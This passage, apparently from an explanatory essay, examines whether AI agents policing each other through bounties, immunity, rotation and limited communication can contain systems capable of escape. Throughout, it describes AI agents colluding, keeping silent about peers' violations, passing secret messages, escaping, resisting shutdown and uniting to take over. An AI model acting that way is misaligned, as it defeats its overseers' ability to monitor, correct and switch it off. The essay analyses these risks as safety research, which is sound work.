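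Drexler thinks developers can readily create the conditions on the right and will often want to anyway. To get a reliable answer, they might ask several different systems for proposals and have other systems look for flaws. Any one of these critics could expose a deception. Developers could also use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier problems, so the systems can't build a relationship.

Drexler repeated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, as part of a larger scheme. AI systems would propose competing plans, people would choose among them with advice from AI critics, and specialised agents would carry out the steps while other agents monitored them and reported to people. Drexler says that people don't need a breakthrough in alignment to use advanced AI safely.

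Much of the disagreement is about how well designers can control the information AI systems have. Drexler assumes that designers can limit what each system receives during development and use. But the AIs Yudkowsky describes could collude without sending each other messages, and might need only a rough idea of each other's code. The Multi-Box protocol shows how hard it may be to keep that information from them. It forbids giving a new system a large memory, partly so that the system can't simulate its peers, but every proof a system posts comes with a description of its hardware and software that the other systems can read.

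One honest critic is enough if people can check its objection, as they could with an objection about a server invoice. But if one critic warns that a design hides a superintelligence and nine others deny it, people may not know which to believe. Stopping after any objection would be safer, but a few false objections could then block all useful work.

For systems far beyond human ability, Yudkowsky's argument is hard to dismiss, because making the systems more different from each other doesn't remove what they gain from a deal. But the argument assumes that the systems can verify each other's commitments, an ability nobody has demonstrated. Drexler's conditions seem a better guide for systems that people can still partly understand.

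Even if Drexler is right, his argument does little to support the mutual enforcement schemes described earlier, because many of them have the features in the left column. Hall's AIs deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cooperated. Goertzel and Pitt's AGIs have similar ethics and inspect each other's minds, and Brin's AIs keep lasting identities. These features help members detect and punish violations, but also help them collude.

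### Immunity and protection for defectors

Leniency programmes are meant to break up human cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016 for fixing prices. MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Other members received smaller reductions, which depended partly on how soon they cooperated.

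Immunity could work on AI agents even without a bounty. Suppose each of the two silent agents gains $s$ in a round if nobody exposes them, but has to pay a fine $F$ if its partner confesses first or an audit finds them out. If the chance of exposure is $h$ per round, silence is worthwhile only when

$$(1-h)s \ge hF, \quad \text{or} \quad h \le \frac{s}{s+F}.$$

With a gain of 1 point and a fine of 30, an agent should confess once it thinks the chance of exposure is above about 3 percent per round, however patient it is. Each agent's doubts can also increase the other's, because an agent that expects its partner to confess has a reason to confess first. Immunity is much less effective if the agents are confident that neither will confess, for example because they are copies or can read each other's code.

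A potential defector may also fear revenge. In *A Mechanism for Destabilizing Cartels*, Banerjee (2023) proposed that an online platform promise to protect the income of any seller that undercuts a cartel if the other sellers then retaliate by lowering their own prices. Idowu and colleagues present this as a form of leniency, although it doesn't require anyone to confess.

In Banerjee's example, two sellers would charge $5 and $5.50 under normal competition, but they collude and charge $8 and $8.50. The first seller then lowers its price to $6 and sells 20 units, earning $120. The second retaliates by cutting its price to $5.50. The first matches that price but sells only 10 units, earning $55. The platform then pays the first seller an extra $6.50 per unit, which brings its income back to $120.

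Each seller wants to be the one with this protection, so they race to cut prices. Banerjee proves that, for a broad class of cartel strategies, the only stable outcome is an immediate return to competitive prices, so the platform never has to pay. Unlike a one-time bounty, the promise works no matter how much sellers value future profits, because it covers the protected seller's losses for as long as the retaliation lasts.

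The company could make a similar promise to its agents. If the other agents refuse to deal with the buying agent after it reports a peer, the company would make up for the lost cooperation. The agents would have to believe the promise, and it might be very expensive to keep if all the others joined the boycott.

Banerjee's result is theoretical and has limits that matter for AI agents. Banerjee argues that sellers wouldn't stage two small price cuts and share the platform's payments, because no court would enforce their illegal agreement and the seller that got the money would keep it. AI systems that could verify each other's commitments wouldn't need a court. A cartel can also retaliate on other platforms against a seller that cuts its price, and one platform may not be able to afford to cover that seller's losses.

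### Limiting communication

Cutting the channels between agents makes it harder for them to plan a violation or arrange a payment. Human regulators have tried this too. When container shipping companies seemed to be signalling price increases through public announcements, the European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, and did not fine them. Governments also use sealed bids in auctions, so that a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing in time to respond.

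Idowu and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI agents. A platform could allow only messages that a task requires, give each agent different information, or delay reports of what other agents have done. An agent would then find it harder to tell whether its partners were keeping their agreement.

However, agents can reach a bad outcome without communicating. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that choose their pricing algorithms independently and care only about immediate profit. This rules out both open and tacit collusion, but prices still repeatedly rise to the level a cartel would charge. A bounty would not help, since neither firm has an agreement to report. High prices alone therefore don't prove collusion.

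Limiting communication also has drawbacks. The repair agent needs weather forecasts from the forecasting agent, and both need to coordinate with the buying agent during a storm. Agents might also get around the limits by using other signals, such as the timing or order of their actions. Idowu and colleagues add that agents may be unable to report collusion if designers restrict their communication too much. The company could avoid this by limiting messages between agents while letting each agent contact the company's staff freely.

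### Varied models and new partners

Enforcers that use different models are less likely to all settle on the same harmful behaviour. Idowu and colleagues cite experiments by Keppo and colleagues in which both larger groups and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* is more pessimistic about relying on varied training or randomness, because even small models learned to collude despite a lot of randomness and instructions not to. This result is evidence against randomness as a remedy, but it doesn't show that separately trained models would collude as much. Still, variety probably can't be the only safeguard, and it has the drawbacks described earlier.

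New members can also disrupt existing collusion. Until 2012, the three mobile phone operators in France avoided offering low-cost brands that would compete with their main ones. Then a fourth operator entered the market, and all three introduced cheaper brands. An AI platform could likewise keep adding agents that have never learned to cooperate with the old ones. This won't work if the new agents are copies of the existing ones.

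Rotation goes further by regularly changing who works with whom. Tirole argued that long relationships help people form coalitions against their employer, and that this could explain why organisations use outside consultants and officials who move between posts. In the silence model, if the company separates the two agents with a 10 percent chance after each round, their effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.855, and the bounty needed to break their silence falls from 20 points to about 7.

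This calculation assumes that the arrangement ends when the agents separate. If the whole group shuns informers, an agent that reports one partner will be shunned by the next one too. Hiding the agents' identities from each other would help, but it would also prevent peers from shunning violators, so the company would have to apply the sanctions itself.

Agents that have worked together for a long time may also have more information about each other's normal behaviour, and frequent rotation would waste some of it. The company could rotate only the agents that investigate violations and leave the others with their usual partners. Investigators that have never worked with the accused might be less likely to protect it. But if all the investigators are copies of one model, rotating them may replace one enforcer that doesn't report violations with another.

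## Why critics say the escape problem remains

Bounties, immunity and rotation could all make a mutual scheme work better, but many critics doubt that any such improvement would contain a system capable of escaping. Some of their reasons already apply to the agents companies use today, while others apply only to systems far more capable than people.

### Most of the enforcers must already be safe

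Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that having AGIs police each other is useful only if the group's goals are compatible with human ones. The arrangement protects people if a single AGI goes wrong, but not if most of them have flawed programming. They therefore call enforcement proposals "implementation variants" of proposals for internal constraints. On this view, people who build several AIs to police each other still need to know how to give an AI safe goals.

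Simple arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose nine systems each have an 80 percent chance of having safe goals, and these chances are independent. The chance that a majority are safe is then 98 percent. But if each system has only a 40 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a safe majority is 27 percent, which is worse than relying on a single system. Voting makes the group more reliable than a single system only if each system's chance of being safe is above 50 percent.

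It is also doubtful that the systems would be independent of each other. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AGI designers to rely heavily on earlier techniques, so one flaw could appear in all nine systems. They add that there may be no natural distinction between a collection of AGIs and a single AGI spread over many computers.

The best reply is that enforcers don't need safe goals in general, only a reason to enforce the rules. Hall, Brin and Madison all hoped that self-interest would provide one. An agent that wants only processing power, for example, may still report violations honestly if it gets more for doing so. This seems reasonable for false invoices but is less convincing for an escape, because the violator may be able to offer the enforcer more than the company can, and an enforcer with unsafe goals may want to escape too.

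Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument doesn't require superintelligence, and it already has some support. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model. They had no duty to police each other, but their silence shows how widely a group can share the same failing.

### Who guards the guards?

The Roman poet Juvenal joked that there was no point in putting wives under guard, because nobody could trust the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the problem in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If the guards need guards, those need guards too, and so on without end, but Hurwicz observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

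Armstrong's chain avoids an endless series of checkers by starting with people, who check the first and simplest AI. But that AI has to be trustworthy, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think creating it may be no easier than creating a trustworthy superintelligence. This seems too pessimistic, since people could spend years testing a system only slightly more capable than themselves. The later links may be the bigger problem. If each of ten links has an independent 95 percent chance of judging the next one correctly, the whole chain works only about 60 percent of the time.

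Hurwicz suggested arranging the guards in a circle. The first guards the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Three guards are then enough, instead of infinitely many, and none of them is at the top. Hurwicz added the condition that watching a guard must make that guard truthful. If the three agree to split the treasure, the circle achieves nothing. Critics of mutual enforcement mostly doubt that the condition would hold.

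Hurwicz also described ways in which the series can end without a circle:

- Some people refuse to take part in corruption because of their own ethics, and have enough power or respect to discourage others. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they were rare but real.
- Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt officials, so they act as guardians above the supervisor.
- Ambition can make officials enforce the rules. In one agency, members took bribes and passed a share up through several levels of supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. It advanced their careers and protected them from blame.
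- Some barriers don't need a guard at all, such as a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit.

An AI intervenor would be a system with safe goals, so relying on one raises Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection again. The voters are a better model for the electricity company. Its series of guards then ends with human staff, who can replace any of the twelve agents, including those that review the others. The staff can also run their own stings, staging a violation to see which agents don't report it.

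This is a good answer for present systems, although the staff still have to understand what the agents did. It stops working if the agents become able to prevent their own replacement, or if people can no longer tell a good enforcer from a bad one. Hurwicz was writing about human institutions, and even for those he did not claim that every rule can be enforced. He noted that Prohibition in the United States was never effectively enforced.

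### A system that outgrows its guards

A mutual scheme also needs its members to stay comparable in strength. Sotala and Yampolskiy list three ways AGIs could suddenly become much more numerous or intelligent. A conceptual breakthrough might let them run on far less hardware, they might use fast computers to design even faster ones, or they might become intelligent enough to improve their own software at an increasing rate.

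A *hard takeoff* is a very rapid improvement in an AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the term is relative, because it means an event too fast for any outside observer to stop. Even a network of AGIs a hundred times more intelligent than a network of only people might therefore lose to a more sophisticated AGI.

Suppose that the enforcers together have $K$ times the ability of a rogue system when it starts to improve. If its ability doubles every $T$ hours while theirs stays the same, it catches up with them after

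$$T\log_2 K$$

hours. Eleven peers that are each as capable as the repair agent would have about 3.5 doublings in which to stop it. A network with a hundred times the agent's ability would have about 6.6. Making the enforcers nine times as strong therefore gives them less than twice as much time.

The main reply to this argument is that responding sooner helps much more. If the repair agent's ability doubles every day, staff who check the logs once a week may find it 128 times as capable, and would be too late to stop it. Peers that notice within an hour would find it only 3 percent more capable and could still stop it easily. If its ability doubles every ten minutes, however, it grows 64-fold in that hour, and the peers are too late as well.

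These figures represent ability as a single number, and nobody knows how fast a real takeoff would be. The enforcers could also improve themselves to keep up, as the Sheriff in *Trustworthy Computing* is meant to do. But somebody would then have to check after each change that they were still trustworthy.

A dangerous system might never join the scheme. People who try to seize power usually need many helpers, any of whom might reveal the plan. An AI could copy itself instead, so the enforcers would have to detect the attempt some other way, wherever it happened. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that several writers consider AGI much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. They add that advanced research tends to require large investments that might be detectable even without extreme surveillance. But they also think a single nation's refusal to cooperate with AGI regulation might lead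 to catastrophe, and a worldwide enforcement scheme would have the same weakness.

Today's agents can already acquire resources quickly by renting servers and starting copies of themselves, and a peer system can monitor for both. The full argument applies only to a system that can rapidly make itself much more intelligent, or one that develops without a capable enforcer monitoring it.

### Enforcers strong enough to take over

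Making the enforcers stronger creates another danger. The forum post *preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory* proposes several "extremely powerful AI guardians", each built and trained separately, that would monitor each other and stop dangerous AIs. The author calls the idea speculative and is not confident it would work. If the guardians can stop any other AI in the world, people probably can't stop them and have to hope they never unite. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly think the greatest challenge for AGI enforcement is making sure most of the AGIs are safe and don't unite against people.

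A crude model shows how little room there is. In this model, each of the company's twelve agents has a strength of 1, and the stronger side wins any conflict. The table shows the outcomes for different levels of human strength, which includes all the tools people reliably control.

| Strength of people | If one agent rebels | If all twelve unite |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | People can stop it alone | People can stop them |
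| 5 | People can stop it alone | The agents win |
| 0.5 | People need help from other agents | The agents win |

People are safe from a united group only in the first row, where they could also stop a single rebel without the other agents' help. In the last row, where they need that help most, they have no protection if the agents unite. Adding agents can make matters worse, since people with a strength of 5 could stop a united group of four agents but not a group of twelve.

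*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such schemes to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths belong to rival factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who exposes a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. A bounty of processing power has the same weakness, because an agent that can take the processing power doesn't need to earn it.

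According to the supplement, the pressure would be greatest if people used misaligned AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence. Success would permanently end these AIs' chance to gain control, so they would have an especially strong reason to unite shortly before they finished. The supplement also claims that current AIs can send each other secret messages even when developers trained them separately. If so, separate training would not stop the guardians in the forum post from coordinating.

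One reply is that the power to stop a system is different from the power to rule, just as a fuse can shut down a machine but can't operate it. The company could let one agent freeze payments and another withdraw registrations, while its staff kept control of the computers' electricity supply. This division of powers works well for agents whose powers come from the company, but less well for agents that can acquire the missing powers themselves. An enforcer that has to stop one of those agents may need similar abilities.

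Another reply is that the agents would have reason to fear each other. After defeating people, each would be left with eleven partners that had just shown they would break their agreements. This might deter systems that can't verify each other's promises, but not the superintelligences in Yudkowsky's argument, which could commit themselves to dividing the gains.

Mutual enforcement still has a useful role in the middle row of the table, where people are strong enough to stop any one agent but may not notice the danger in time. Peers could warn people without being strong enough to stop the agent themselves. Most companies using agents today are probably in the first row, since they can switch all of them off. The full argument concerns systems that could together resist being switched off, and it becomes more serious as people hand over more of the infrastructure those systems would use to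 resist.

### What no program can decide

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make a more general argument that the limits of computers rule out a perfect containment system, however strong or honest the guards are. They start from the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

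Suppose a program, the predictor, could always determine correctly whether any program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes any program's code and uses the predictor to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If the prediction is yes, the contrary program runs forever; otherwise, it stops. Given its own code, the contrary program does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor was wrong.

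Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to safety. Imagine a checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always determines correctly whether program $R$ will harm people when it receives input $D$. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and build a new program called HaltHarm, which first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if $T$ stops, so

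$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist, whether it is run by a person, one AI or many AIs.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example. A program checks the even numbers greater than 2 in order and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is true, the program never opens the safe. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but proving it harmless would also prove the conjecture.

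To extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Critics mostly attack this step. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, agrees that no procedure can check every program, but points out that engineers need to check only particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Designers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

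Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are impossible to contain, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. It proposes building AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every AI to finish its work in a finite number of steps. The electricity company could likewise refuse any agent it can't check, so it doesn't need a verdict on every agent that anyone might write.

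Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They say that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argue that problems like epidemics and climate change require systems without such restrictions, but this argument is a judgement about usefulness and does not follow from the theorem. They also accept that approximate methods might make errors arbitrarily rare, though never impossible. CSER acknowledges that a complex AI may be very hard to predict in practice.

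Pérez-Acle adds that a gatekeeper who watches long enough can catch every program that breaks a rule such as "never open the safe", but cannot clear every program that obeys it. This assumes that each decision must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. However long a correct rulebook for clearing programs is, it leaves out some safe program of about the same length. If the rule is "never escape", watching may catch the violation only after the program has escaped.

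Setting a time limit makes every program checkable, because a gatekeeper can run it in isolation until the limit. But a checker that is always right needs almost all of that time for some programs, so it may be no faster than the program it is checking. Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that real agents are likely to cause these problems. In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper and seldom from ordinary ones. Even against such programs, a gatekeeper can sometimes use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, as long as it doesn't have to classify the cases in between.

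Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, combines the limits of computation with the problem of who supervises the supervisor. A supervisor much simpler than an AGI has blind spots that the AGI could exploit. A supervisor that can represent everything the AGI might do must itself be an AGI, and no general procedure can determine whether an AGI will remain safe after it next modifies itself. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up a level, so in any finite chain of AGIs, nobody has certified the one at the top.

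CSER's reply also applies to this argument. Even if no procedure works for all supervisors, it may still be possible to prove something about one carefully designed supervisor. A supervisor can also be useful without representing everything an agent might do. The buying agent, for example, only had to compare an invoice with a list of orders. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system can be checked at a single moment, at least in principle, and says the result does not show that self-modifying systems are actually unsafe. A company could make each agent stop after every change until it had passed a new check. This is easier with agents that run on a fixed model, because the company decides when to replace the model.

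The mathematical limits already apply to ordinary software, unlike the danger of a joint takeover. Engineers manage by writing programs that are easier to check and accepting some risk of error. The theorems rule out a perfect guarantee for every possible system, but they provide little evidence about how often a particular group of enforcers would fail. Even a very small error rate might be too high if a superintelligence looked for cases its guards could not check.

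### Buying time

Defenders of mutual enforcement can accept much of this criticism and still want to use it with less capable systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy value confinement as "a first line of defense" despite its limits, and peers that report violations could serve a similar purpose. These peers don't have to be perfect while people can still test, replace and switch off the agents, and each violation they catch may help researchers make the next agents safer.

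Delaying uncontrollable AI helps only if researchers use the extra time to learn how to give AIs safe goals. Suppose that this research takes 10 years, and that uncontrollable systems would arrive in 8 years without mutual enforcement and in 12 years with it. The scheme then lets researchers finish two years before the systems arrive. But if its apparent success leads funders to cut the research effort by a quarter, the work takes more than 13 years, and the systems arrive first despite the four-year delay. Any cut of more than a sixth would have the same result.

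Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that confinement software could create a false sense of security, and a group of AIs that appear to be watching each other might create one even more easily. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says schemes like this only become complex enough that people have trouble seeing where they would fail. That is too sweeping for present systems, since people can stage violations and count how many the other AIs report, but it is a reasonable worry about systems whose behaviour people can no longer check.

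A good record could also mislead people. If the electricity company goes five years without an escape, its enforcers may be excellent, or its agents may have been too weak to escape. If the agents were too weak, the record doesn't show that the enforcers could contain next year's model. Staff would learn more by staging violations, but an agent that behaves well in a small test might behave differently when it has a real chance of taking control.

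Meanwhile, people may become less able to manage without the agents. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AGIs to make more and more decisions, until replacing them becomes very difficult even if they no longer obey. They see strong pressure toward this in fields such as finance and warfare, where anyone who waits for a person to approve each decision may lose to a faster rival. In the earlier table, people's strength could fall from 20 to 5 without any agent breaking a rule.

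A company that wants only to gain time could decide in advance when to stop relying on the scheme, for example when its agents pass a certain test of ability or when staff can no longer follow the peers' reports. It would also need a way to keep the electricity running after switching the agents off. Otherwise, when the peers report something serious, staff may have little choice but to leave the agents in charge and watch them more closely.
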